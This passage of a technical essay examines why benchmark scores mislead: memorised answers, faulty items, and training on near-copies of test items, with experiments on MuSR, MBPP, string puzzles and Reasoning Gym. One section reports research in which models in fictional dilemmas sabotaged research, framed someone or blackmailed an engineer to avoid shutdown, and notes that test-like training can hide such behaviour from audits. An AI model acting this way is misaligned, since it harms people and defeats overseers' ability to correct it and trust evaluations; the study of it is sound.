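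A third kind of drop comes from unstable answers, when a model gets an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Kelly and colleagues measured this with 544 new questions in 136 groups of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 86% under a stricter measure, which gives a model credit for a group only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each.

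Much of that fall comes from requiring several correct answers instead of one. A model with an independent 97% chance on each of four questions will get all four right only 89% of the time, even if it has memorised nothing. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every attempt and half from questions it sometimes got right. The leading models found the original questions about as hard as the variants written from them, so there was no sign that the original wording gave them an advantage. A tester who compares one attempt at a published question with consistent success on several new versions will see a drop in almost any model.

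Memorised answers can also lower a score on new items. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition Kelly and colleagues had changed. The score formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a stored answer never causes errors on other items.

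Finally, the new items may be faulty. If 5% of them have a wrong answer on file and the old ones have none, a perfect model will score 5 points lower on the new items. Good items are hard to write, even for people. Zhang and colleagues had a second person solve each of 2,108 draft problems without seeing the intended answer, and discarded about a third because the two answers differed. Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 of 251 groups of questions after finding ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar problems.

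Generators carry an extra risk because one mistake in a template spoils every item it produces. But automatic methods can do well if someone checks the results. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had one language model write questions from textbooks and another verify them. Experts examined random samples and found wrong answers in 3% of the machine-learning questions and none of the finance questions. Islam and colleagues cite error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU.

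### Separating memorisation from the rest

Evaluators can tell memorisation apart from these other causes by giving both sets of items to a second model that has not seen the old ones. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a model with an ability of 45% and a coverage of 60%, the new items are slightly harder.

| | Old items | New items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that saw the old items | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
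| Model that did not | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

The second model's drop of 5 points can't come from stored answers, so it must come from the items themselves. Subtracting it from the first model's drop leaves 33 points for memorisation. The subtraction also removes the average effect of faulty items, provided they affect both models equally. To deal with noise and unstable answers, the tester needs enough items and several attempts at each, scored the same way for both sets.

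This works best when the two models are otherwise identical, as in the experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Singh. If one model is much stronger, a small increase in difficulty may affect the two models differently. Singh went further and gave both models the same items, so there was no difference in difficulty to subtract.

Outsiders who test commercial models rarely have such a twin and have to use a substitute. Zhang and colleagues used models whose training data was older than the benchmark, but those models were so weak at arithmetic problems that their scores might not have shown a modest difference in difficulty. Their human solvers were a better check, though different things are hard for people and for models. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the visual questions were the ones people answered most accurately and models least accurately. Wu and colleagues compared Qwen with Llama,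 which is a reasonable control for recalling the text of a question but a poor one for mathematical skill.

When no suitable second model is available, a drop in scores that grows with the degree of memorisation is useful evidence. If memorisation is the cause, the drop should be largest for the items a model has memorised best and for the models that have memorised the old items best. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of this kind. Harder or faulty new items would also lower scores, but not by more for models that can reproduce the old items.

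### Answers found during the test

A model can also use a stored answer that it hasn't memorised. If it can search the web during a test, it may find a published solution, and an agent working on a computer may come across an answer that the tester left in a file. The size of the model's memory then no longer limits coverage, which becomes the share of items whose answers the model can find in the time it has.

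Keeping items out of the training data doesn't stop a model from finding the answers during the test. A model that finished training before anyone fixed a particular bug could still find the fix online. Drawing new items helps against web search, because nobody has published the answer to a question generated a minute ago. But the generator creates the answer along with the question, and both may end up on the machine where the agent is working. The tester therefore has to store the answers elsewhere and remove the results of earlier runs.

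Kelly and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the models no search or code tools. That works for short questions, but many agent tasks require tools. For those, a tester can run the same items with and without web access, or check the record of what the agent opened. A higher score with web access doesn't prove that the agent found the answers online. It may have looked up documentation, which is a normal part of programming and a skill that carries over to new tasks.

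## Why near-copies in training weaken the prediction

Random items protect a test against stored answers because each stored answer is useful for only one item. But a model trained on near-copies of the items may have learned a rule that solves many of them at once. A generator with billions of items can then be as easy to prepare for as a short list.

### The premise that fails

When each of N items is equally likely to be drawn, a model with room for B answers can gain at most (B/N)(1 − a) unearned points, but only if a stored answer doesn't help with any other item. This condition is true by definition in Orton's model of the game, because storing a move for one position doesn't change the player's usual policy, so play in positions outside the memorisation set can't improve.

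Training a language model, by contrast, changes weights that the model uses for every item, so training on one baker problem can change its answer to another. In the game's terms, training alters the usual policy as well as the memorisation set. In an extreme case, Song and Ye's small models learned a general rule for modular division.

### Forty rules for 40 billion items

Suppose a generator has 40 templates, each with 10⁹ possible settings of its values, and every item is equally likely. That makes 4 × 10¹⁰ items, with an entropy of

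ln(4 × 10¹⁰) = ln 40 + ln 10⁹ ≈ 3.7 + 20.7 = 24.4 nats

Of the uncertainty about an item, 3.7 nats come from the template and 20.7 nats from the values. An 8-billion-parameter model that used its whole capacity to store 10-bit answers could hold 2.9 billion of them, or 7% of the items. But if one rule solves every item from a template, 40 rules are enough for the whole test. Even if each rule took as much memory as 1,000 stored answers, all 40 would use only about 1/70,000 of the model's capacity.

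Adding more values does not reduce the coverage of the rules. With ten times as many settings per template, the entropy rises by 2.3 nats and the coverage of stored answers drops to 0.7%, but the 40 rules still solve every item. Adding 40 new templates raises the entropy by only 0.7 nats, yet it halves the coverage of the rules.

Learning the rules also takes much less training data. A developer who draws random items from the generator needs about 171 items on average to see every template, but about 10¹² to see every item. A published set of 500 items contains 12 or 13 examples of each template.

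Coverage therefore has to count classes of items, where a class contains all the items that one rule solves or is supposed to solve. If class j makes up a share qⱼ of the draws, and the model's rule for it works on a share rⱼ of its items, then coverage is

c = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …

When a model only stores answers, each class is a single item and this is the same sum as before. The score formula still applies. A model with an ability of 0.45 and reliable rules for 30 of the 40 templates has a coverage of 0.75, so it scores 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.86. The table compares this model with two others of the same ability, assuming that the rules are useless outside their own templates.

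| Preparation | 500 published items | Fresh items, same templates | Fresh items, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Stored the 500 answers | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| Learned 30 rules | 86% | 86% | 45% |

Comparing published items with fresh ones exposes the stored answers but not the rules.

The number of classes depends on the model as well as the generator. The problems about the baker's rolls and the printer's books form one class for a model that has learned to multiply and then subtract, but two for a model whose method depends on the word "trays". The number of templates in a generator's code is therefore only a rough guide to how many rules a developer would have to teach.

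### What happens to the guarantees

Orton's lemma holds for any random draw, including the draw of a template, so it can limit the number of rules a preparer needs as well as the number of answers. The reasoning behind Theorem 2 also applies to rules. If each stored rule carries a fixed charge, a tester must randomise over classes to keep the preparer's score down, and randomising the values doesn't help.

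The guarantees for frozen models and for long published lists still hold, but they don't help here, because the model with 30 rules would also score 86% across the whole generator.

The salting bound of Dong and colleagues doesn't apply, because items that share a rule aren't independent. Suppose one unknown rule, equally likely to be any of 100 candidates, determines the answers for a billion salts. A model without advice can only guess the rule, so it succeeds 1% of the time. Seven bits of advice can identify the rule, and the model then succeeds on every salt. If the bound applied, seven bits could raise the model's chance of success to only about 2%.

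The proof fails at the step where it multiplies the chances for separate salts. A model with a 1% chance on each of ten problems solves all ten with probability 10⁻²⁰ if the problems are independent, but with probability 1% if one rule governs them all.

Treating the rule as public knowledge would restore independence, but the bound would then put no limit on the model's score. Cryptographers compare an attacker who has advice with the best possible attacker who has none, and the best possible solver of baker problems gets them all right without advice. Testers, by contrast, want to find out whether the model knows the method.

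A tester could remove every shared rule by making the answers arbitrary, as Singh did in LeakScale. But such a test can measure only memory, because a test of skill needs items that a shared method can solve.

### Skill, shortcut or familiarity

A model trained on near-copies may learn the skill the tester wants to measure, a method that works only for one generator, or the test's format.

Training on puzzles can teach a skill that carries over to mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose later training used only logic puzzles. The share of problems in a hard mathematics benchmark that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% before this training to 36% after it. The puzzles were not near-copies of the mathematics problems, so the model must have learned something useful for both, such as how to test a hypothesis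 and backtrack. However, one success in 32 attempts is a lenient standard, and the puzzles may mainly have helped the model use mathematics it already knew.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, give a clear example of a method that works for only one generator. Each of their problems lists some facts and rules about a person, such as "If smart and cautious, sad", and asks whether a conclusion follows. They wrote two generators. One picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows from them, while the other first decides which statements will be true and picks facts and rules to match. Either generator can produce every problem in the set.

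They drew 560,000 problems from each generator and trained BERT, an early language model, on each collection separately. The table shows its accuracy on new problems that require six steps of reasoning. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on facts-first problems | Tested on answers-first problems |
|---|---|---|
| Facts-first problems | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first problems | 69.2% | 99.0% |

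BERT was large enough to learn the correct method, since Zhang, Li and colleagues constructed a set of weights that solves every problem. But training led it to rely on statistical clues instead. For example, more rules make more conclusions provable, so the answer to a facts-first problem with over 40 rules is usually "true". Training on both facts-first and answers-first problems gave high accuracy on both, but accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly altered the answers-first generator.

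*Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) repeated the experiment with BERT and found the same failure, but another model, SIP-BART, was almost perfect on all three test sets whichever generator supplied its training data. A tester who used only one generator would have given both models high marks.

Familiarity with a test's format can also be mistaken for knowledge. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question. The researchers then hid the options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The lead shrank to less than a point. On two other benchmarks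 that normally use this second format, the newer models had no significant lead, but converting the questions to multiple choice gave them a lead of 11 to 12 points. The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions, but there was little sign that they had more knowledge.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, make a similar argument about mathematical reasoning. Developers had reported that fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher on average than the original. Wang and Heckel gave every version extra reinforcement learning before testing it. They trained first on one solved problem, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. The fine-tuned versions' lead almost disappeared, although one trained on a stronger model's output stayed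 ahead.

They attribute most of the original lead to familiarity with the task. As a check, they trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the gains probably didn't depend on particular questions. But because both halves come from one benchmark, the check can't show whether the models became familiar with the format or learned a method for MATH-style problems. Memorised answers may also have contributed, since Wu and colleagues found that this Qwen model could complete over half of MATH-500 from memory.

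*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sorts learned rules by where they work. Some solve only the training examples. Shortcuts also solve new examples from the same source but fail on examples from other sources, where the intended solution still works. Fresh test items from the same generator rule out stored answers, but a model can pass them with either a shortcut or real skill.

The model with 30 rules would score 86% on fresh items whichever kind of rule it had learned. If the rules amount to the skill being tested, 86% is a fair estimate of that skill. If they work only for this generator, the earlier score of 45% is a closer estimate. If the model has only become familiar with the format, 45% may have been too low because the unfamiliar format lowered its score.

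Choosing between these explanations requires other evidence. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) points out that psychologists who test animals consider an animal's previous training and familiarity with the equipment before concluding that it has a skill. Outsiders who test commercial models rarely know the models' training history in that detail.

### Is this kind of training legitimate?

Researchers agree that developers should not train on the test questions themselves. Training on other questions of the same kind is more controversial. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call it "not a malpractice" and compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone train this way instead of banning the practice.

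Such training also makes a model more useful if people often ask for help with baker problems. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this as a fundamental objection to their own work on near-copies. Developers may not need models that generalise far beyond their training data if they can bring all common tasks into it. Widening the training data has also worked elsewhere in machine learning. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), it was the only earlier approach that had made significant progress against shortcuts in classifiers.

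Many developers rule out training on individual test questions but not on similar tasks. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) accepts training on related tasks or capabilities but not leaking particular test questions, and it audits about 6 million training examples for overlap with its benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find reused or closely paraphrased problems. Training data could pass such checks and still teach a rule for every template in the test, if its problems were worded differently enough from the test items.

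Competition encourages developers to train on near-copies of test items. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that teams at AI labs inevitably build training environments close to the benchmarks. He argues that benchmarks are especially easy to train for because a computer can check the answers. A public generator makes this even easier because it supplies unlimited practice problems and the answers needed to reward the model.

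Spiesberger and colleagues accept the practical objection but give two replies. First, the usual theory of test scores assumes that training and test data are strictly separate, so anyone who drops that assumption should say so. Second, a model that perfectly handles everything similar to its training data may still fail on something different. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, draws a related distinction in *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* between retrieving a stored "program template" for a known task and adapting to a new one.

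Even if the training is legitimate, then, the score supports a narrower claim. It shows that the model can solve these 40 kinds of problem, but not that it can turn any short story into arithmetic. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test:

- **Buying a tool for a known job.** A bakery chain with 40 kinds of stock calculation needs only the narrower claim, as long as its real problems resemble the generator's. The logic experiment is a warning here, because BERT failed when only the mix of problems changed.
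- **Comparing models.** Differences in preparation can change the ranking. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia until all three received the same extra training, after which none was clearly ahead.
- **Predicting performance on unfamiliar work.** The narrower claim says little about this, since new work may need rules the model hasn't learned.
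- **Checking for safe behaviour.** A model trained on scenarios like those in the test might refuse to reveal passwords in all of them and still reveal one in a different situation.
- **Looking for dangerous abilities.** Too little familiarity is also a risk, because it can hide what a model can do. On a medical benchmark, Wang and Heckel found that models with low initial scores did about as well as human doctors after extra training on the task.

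### The revised prediction

Randomising the values in test items prevents a model from looking up memorised answers, provided the generator can produce many more items than the model can store. The kind of problem must also be unpredictable to prevent the model from relying on learned rules.

High entropy over items doesn't guarantee this. Zhang, Li and colleagues considered drawing uniformly from all possible logic problems, which would have maximised entropy. They decided against it because more than 99.99% of the problems would have had the maximum number of rules and descriptive words. They instead used two generators that produce problems of many different sizes, with somewhat lower entropy over items.

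Having many kinds of problem isn't enough either if the developer knows them all. At 10,000 bits per rule, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold 2.9 million rules, far more than the number of templates a team of test writers is likely to produce. The tester therefore has to rely on the developer not having trained on the kinds that appear in the test. If the 40 templates were drawn at random from 4,000, and the model had learned rules for only 30 of the 4,000, those rules would add 0.4 points to its expected score instead of 41.

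## Experiments with models trained on near-copies

If training on near-copies teaches a model a rule, its score should rise on new items of the same kind and stay about the same on other tests of the skill. Several recent experiments checked one or both parts of this prediction. Most found the rise on new items, although on one benchmark near-copies barely helped. The second part had less support, because some gains carried over to quite different tests.

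### Near-copies in an open model's training data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its language model Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues searched this data for near-copies of test items, which they call semantic duplicates. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the much larger text from the first stage, about 260 gigabytes altogether.

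A program turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picked the texts whose lists were closest to each test item's. Gemini 3 Flash then judged 100 candidates per test item from each of five datasets, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the ones Flash accepted.

One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, is to write a function that flattens a nested list (a list that contains other lists). The training data included a function that does this by calling itself on each inner list, while the benchmark's answer keeps a stack of unfinished lists. The two programs look quite different, but a model that has learned to write either one has learned the task.

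Every MBPP problem had at least one near-copy in the data, and so did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Spiesberger and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds. When checked against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge missed up to 30% of the pairs where one task contained the other.

The judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't near-copies. These errors add up because a single accepted candidate is enough to count a problem as having a near-copy. Even a judge that wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated texts would find a false near-copy among 100 candidates for 63% of problems. The CodeForces figure therefore depends heavily on the second check. The MBPP figure is more reliable because about 40% of the closest candidates were near-copies.

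The search also found word-for-word copies. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, was in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran the near-copies they had found through the filters that developers use to remove test items.

| Filter | CodeForces near-copies removed | MBPP near-copies removed |
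|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Shared runs of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3's filters | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filters | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half at random to measure how training on near-copies affects scores. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or near-copies of one half, then tested it on the original items from both halves. If only the seen half improves, the model has probably stored answers. They also tested it on a control benchmark that measures the same skill. When the unseen half improves but the control doesn't, they call the result shallow generalisation.

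MuSR, the third benchmark alongside MBPP and ZebraLogic, sets reasoning problems in short stories such as murder mysteries. The controls were TrueDetective (detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic and HumanEval (more Python tasks) for MBPP. The ranges in the table cover several ways of writing near-copies.

| Benchmark and score before training | Trained on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
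|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0% | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, 66.0% | Near-copies | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% → 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Near-copies | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% → 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP, 46.4% | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, 46.4% | Near-copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

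On MuSR, training on copies of 125 problems raised the score by 20 points or more, and by the same amount on the half the model had trained on as on the half it hadn't. Stored answers contributed almost nothing, even when the model had trained on exact copies. By the score formula, going from 66% to 87% takes a coverage of about 0.63, which the model reached on problems it had never seen. A tester who replaced every MuSR problem with a fresh one of the same kind would have missed the whole effect. Familiarity with the topic doesn't explain the gain either, since training on the closest texts that weren't near-copies changed the score by less than 3 points.

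It is harder to tell whether the model learned something narrow. Its score on TrueDetective, the control, barely changed, but it started at 28%, and guessing gives about 24%. If those stories are far too hard for the model, its reasoning could have improved somewhat without raising its score. The training examples also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and a better teacher produced larger gains, so the model may have learned partly from the quality of the reasoning in those solutions.

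The results on ZebraLogic were very different. Three of the four recipes for near-copies changed the scores on both halves by at most about 2 points. The fourth shuffled the puzzle, replaced its subject matter (colours with shapes, say) and reworded the text, and it lowered both scores by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the test. But Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, so many "unseen" puzzles weren't new to it, and it may already have learned most of what it could from near-copies.

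On MBPP, training on exact copies added 17 points on the seen half and only 2 on the unseen half. This is expected from stored answers, and fresh items would have removed most of the gain. Training on near-copies added 9 points on the seen half and 7 on the unseen half.

Training on near-copies of MBPP also raised the HumanEval score by 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score, so the generalisation wasn't shallow. The model may have become better at Python, or the two benchmarks may be so alike that near-copies of one are also near-copies of the other, which would make HumanEval a poor control. The scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the 7-point gain on MBPP could be chance, and the 12-point gain on HumanEval is only about twice its standard error.

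### A realistic dose

The extra training in those experiments consisted entirely of copies. A real training set is mostly other text, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common near-copies are. Of the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP item, about 40% were near-copies of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts overall.

They then trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second run, they replaced 500 of these with near-copies of MuSR problems, four for each of the 125 problems in the seen half. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on near-copies scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than those trained only on ordinary examples, and 13 to 17 points higher on the seen half.

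For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean model got worse. Its score on the unseen half fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten, and near-copies had made no difference on that half after five passes. The evidence from the two Qwen models is stronger, because near-copies had already given them a significant lead after five passes.

The number of near-copies per problem is realistic, but the total may not be. The per-problem estimate comes from MBPP, which had a near-copy for every problem, while the researchers found none for MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Because 125 problems were copied at once, near-copies also made up 5% of the training set. However, developers now deliberately generate rephrased training data on a large scale, so some closed training sets may contain more near-copies than Olmo 3's.

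### Rephrased GPQA questions in a released model

In 2026 a German research consortium accidentally trained a model on rephrased test questions. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe the model, Soofi S, in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. It has about 30 billion parameters. About 0.05% of the data in its second phase of training consisted of rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues compare this dataset to benchmark-based data in the training sets of Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, so some developers evidently train on near-copies of practice questions routinely.

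One of the 25 benchmarks was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that has no practice set. Its test questions are labelled "train" by default on the website that hosts them. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it took GPQA's test questions along with the other benchmarks' practice questions.

During this phase, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% (from 64 correct answers to 86). Its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points over the same period, so the GPQA gain didn't look odd. Outsiders found the questions by reading the published dataset, and the consortium withdrew its GPQA scores.

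Nobody trained a clean version of Soofi S, so the effect of the leak is uncertain. Nemotron 3 Nano is a reasonable stand-in because it has the same architecture. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. Its lead was only 1.1 points on the science and technology part of MMLU and 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, and it was 0.2 points behind on the harder MMLU-Pro. Most of the 9.6 points may therefore have come from the leak, but GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the standard error of that lead is about 5 points.

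The case also can't show whether the model memorised answers or learned how to do GPQA-style questions, because the leak covered the whole test and left no unseen part for comparison.

Droste and colleagues now choose data from a checked list for each benchmark, which deals with the cause. They also screen training data for strings of words shared with test items. Judging by the filter results for Olmo 3, that screen would miss most rephrased questions and would be unlikely to catch those translated into German.

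### String puzzles and a change of method

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, used reinforcement learning to study how far a learned method generalizes. Each puzzle gives the model an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model has to find inputs that produce that output.

For example, a function might replace each digit with its remainder after division by 5. The output 2041 could come from 2041, 7041, 2546 or any of 13 other inputs. A model can work backwards one digit at a time, since a 2 must have come from a 2 or a 7. It can also guess whole inputs and check them, which succeeds on average once in 625 tries. With ten digits, working backwards takes ten steps instead of four, but a guess succeeds only once in about 10 million tries.

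Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50,000 puzzles built from 18 functions, asking for two inputs each time. The model scored about 90% on six other functions of the same kind. They then made the puzzles harder in several ways. Accuracy stayed above 80% when they asked for three to six inputs, but was 6% after the largest change, which was to use functions whose outputs are longer or shorter than their inputs.

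A language model sorted the written reasoning by method. The trained model worked backwards 85% of the time on the six new functions, but less than half the time on the three hardest sets, where it otherwise guessed whole strings. In most failures, it kept guessing in a loop until it reached its length limit.

A second model was trained on an equal mixture of these puzzles and ones with exactly one correct input. It did about as well as the first model on the six new functions, but on the harder sets it worked backwards almost twice as often and was much more accurate, with a particularly large improvement on the functions that change length. This is surprising, because the hard puzzles require several inputs, so puzzles with a single answer resemble them less than the original training puzzles do. Further experiments by Pang and Wang suggest that extra variety or difficulty in the training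 set wasn't the main reason.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning favours steps that raise the chance of success. If a puzzle has only one answer, guesses rarely succeed, so working backwards earns rewards much more reliably. Two other changes that penalise guessing, a shorter length limit and extra conditions on the digits, also made the model work backwards more often.

The model whose training set was three-quarters single-answer puzzles worked backwards most often, but it was less accurate than the model trained on the equal mixture. It made more mistakes carrying out the method and had less practice at finding several different answers.

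Pang and Wang also used a simple classifier to predict each model's choice of method from its internal state. For the first model, the classifier could partly predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning about the function, so this model seems to have chosen largely by habit. For the second, it could do so only after the model had analysed the function.

Both models passed the six new functions, which are new templates and not just new values. A tester who uses a few new templates may therefore fail to discover that a model will stop using its method on harder puzzles.

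The 6% could mislead in the other direction, because someone who saw only that score might conclude that the model had never learned to work backwards. The score formula assumes that a model applies every rule it has stored, so it doesn't allow for a model that has learned a rule but doesn't use it.

### Public generators as training environments

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 public generators for reinforcement learning, covering algebra, geometry, logic, games and other subjects. Each generator has adjustable difficulty and a program that checks answers.

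Researchers often train and test a model on items from the same generator. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), for instance, generated 20,000 puzzles in the style of Reasoning Gym, trained on 19,800 and tested on the other 200. This is a sensible way to check that a training method works. But the model has practised on thousands of near-copies of the test items, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on other kinds of puzzle.

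To see whether such practice helps on other tasks, Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one category and tested it on a task they had left out. Within a category, gains ranged from 2 points on cognition puzzles to 11.7 on algebra. Each test had only 50 problems, so a gain of 2 points means one more problem solved.

Some gains across categories were larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 24% to 53% and the geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on games raised the algebra score by 22 points. A few combinations slightly lowered scores, but overall these results suggest that practice on one generator also helps with tasks from others.

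Part of the improvement may come from better formatting. The training gave a small reward for putting answers in the required format, and the models learned this quickly. If the original model had lost marks for badly formatted answers, learning the format would have raised its scores in every category.

The same doubt applies to the tests on outside benchmarks. After training on the mathematical generators, Qwen gained 9.7 points on MATH but only 0.5 on GSM8K. The GSM8K prompt included eight solved examples, which show a model how to present its answers, while the MATH prompt had none. Llama 3.2 3B, trained in the same way, gained 1.1 points on MATH and 0.5 on GSM8K, both small enough to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also found that a related Qwen model could recite much of MATH-500, which is another reason for caution about the 9.7-point gain.

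Breadth of training seems to matter. *Gym-V* (2026) reports a similar experiment with visual puzzles and games, in which training on a broad range of tasks carried over to other categories but narrow training could lower scores elsewhere. In the worst cases, as with Pang and Wang's first model, training had taught a default strategy that worked on the practice tasks and was wrong for the new ones. But breadth isn't always necessary. The model in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, which practised only on logic puzzles and improved at mathematics, also improved on larger puzzle grids than it had trained on.

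### Tests of behaviour

Near-copies can also affect tests of how a model behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on three fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across the three.

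The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This only reduced the rate to 15%. When they rewrote the assistant's responses to include its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits, so a model that misbehaves on 1% of test dilemmas rather than 22% may look much safer than it is. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

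Training that looked less like the test worked better. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data improved test results as much as training on 85 million tokens from the largest set of dilemmas resembling the test, and the model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and stories about well-behaved AI systems. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the documents showed what to do in the test.

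The content of the advice strongly affected the misbehaviour rate. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate after training was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the users' questions were of the same kind.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

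### How well the revised prediction holds

The MuSR results fit the prediction that near-copies raise scores on fresh items of a familiar kind, both in the split-half experiment and at the realistic dose. The string puzzle results also fit, since the model solved new functions of the same kind. The results for near-copies of MBPP fit too, though less certainly. The ZebraLogic results don't fit, because near-copies produced no gain. The results for exact copies of MBPP fit the original prediction about stored answers, since most of the copies' effect disappeared on the unseen half.

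The best evidence that the gain disappears on unfamiliar items is that performance collapsed on functions that change length and that Anthropic's dilemma training did not improve the audits. The flat result on the MuSR control adds little, because the model was close to guessing on it. The rise in HumanEval scores, the gains across Reasoning Gym's categories and the effects of the advice data go against the prediction, although better formatting may account for some of the Reasoning Gym gains.

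The prediction is wrong to assume that the items alone determine how widely a learned rule applies. In these experiments, it also depended on how the model was taught. Adding single-answer puzzles changed which method a model used on unfamiliar puzzles, and rewriting the answers to the same kind of question reduced the misbehaviour rate from 19% to about 1%. So knowing that a developer trained on near-copies is not enough to tell whether a high score reflects a narrow rule or a broad skill.

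## Ways to test a model that has seen near-copies

Testers rarely know what a model has practised on, but they control the test. They can set kinds of task that the developer didn't expect, hide the items, give every model the same practice first, or combine so many benchmarks that preparing for all of them takes a lot of resources. Only unfamiliar tasks directly reduce the share of items that learned rules can solve. The other methods limit what developers can find out about the items, make preparation more equal, or increase the resources it takes.

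### Unfamiliar kinds of task

François Chollet started the ARC-AGI benchmarks in 2019 to test whether a system can solve problems that nobody prepared it for. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People wrote the tasks by hand and gave each one a different rule, so in principle a developer would have to teach a system a separate rule for every task.

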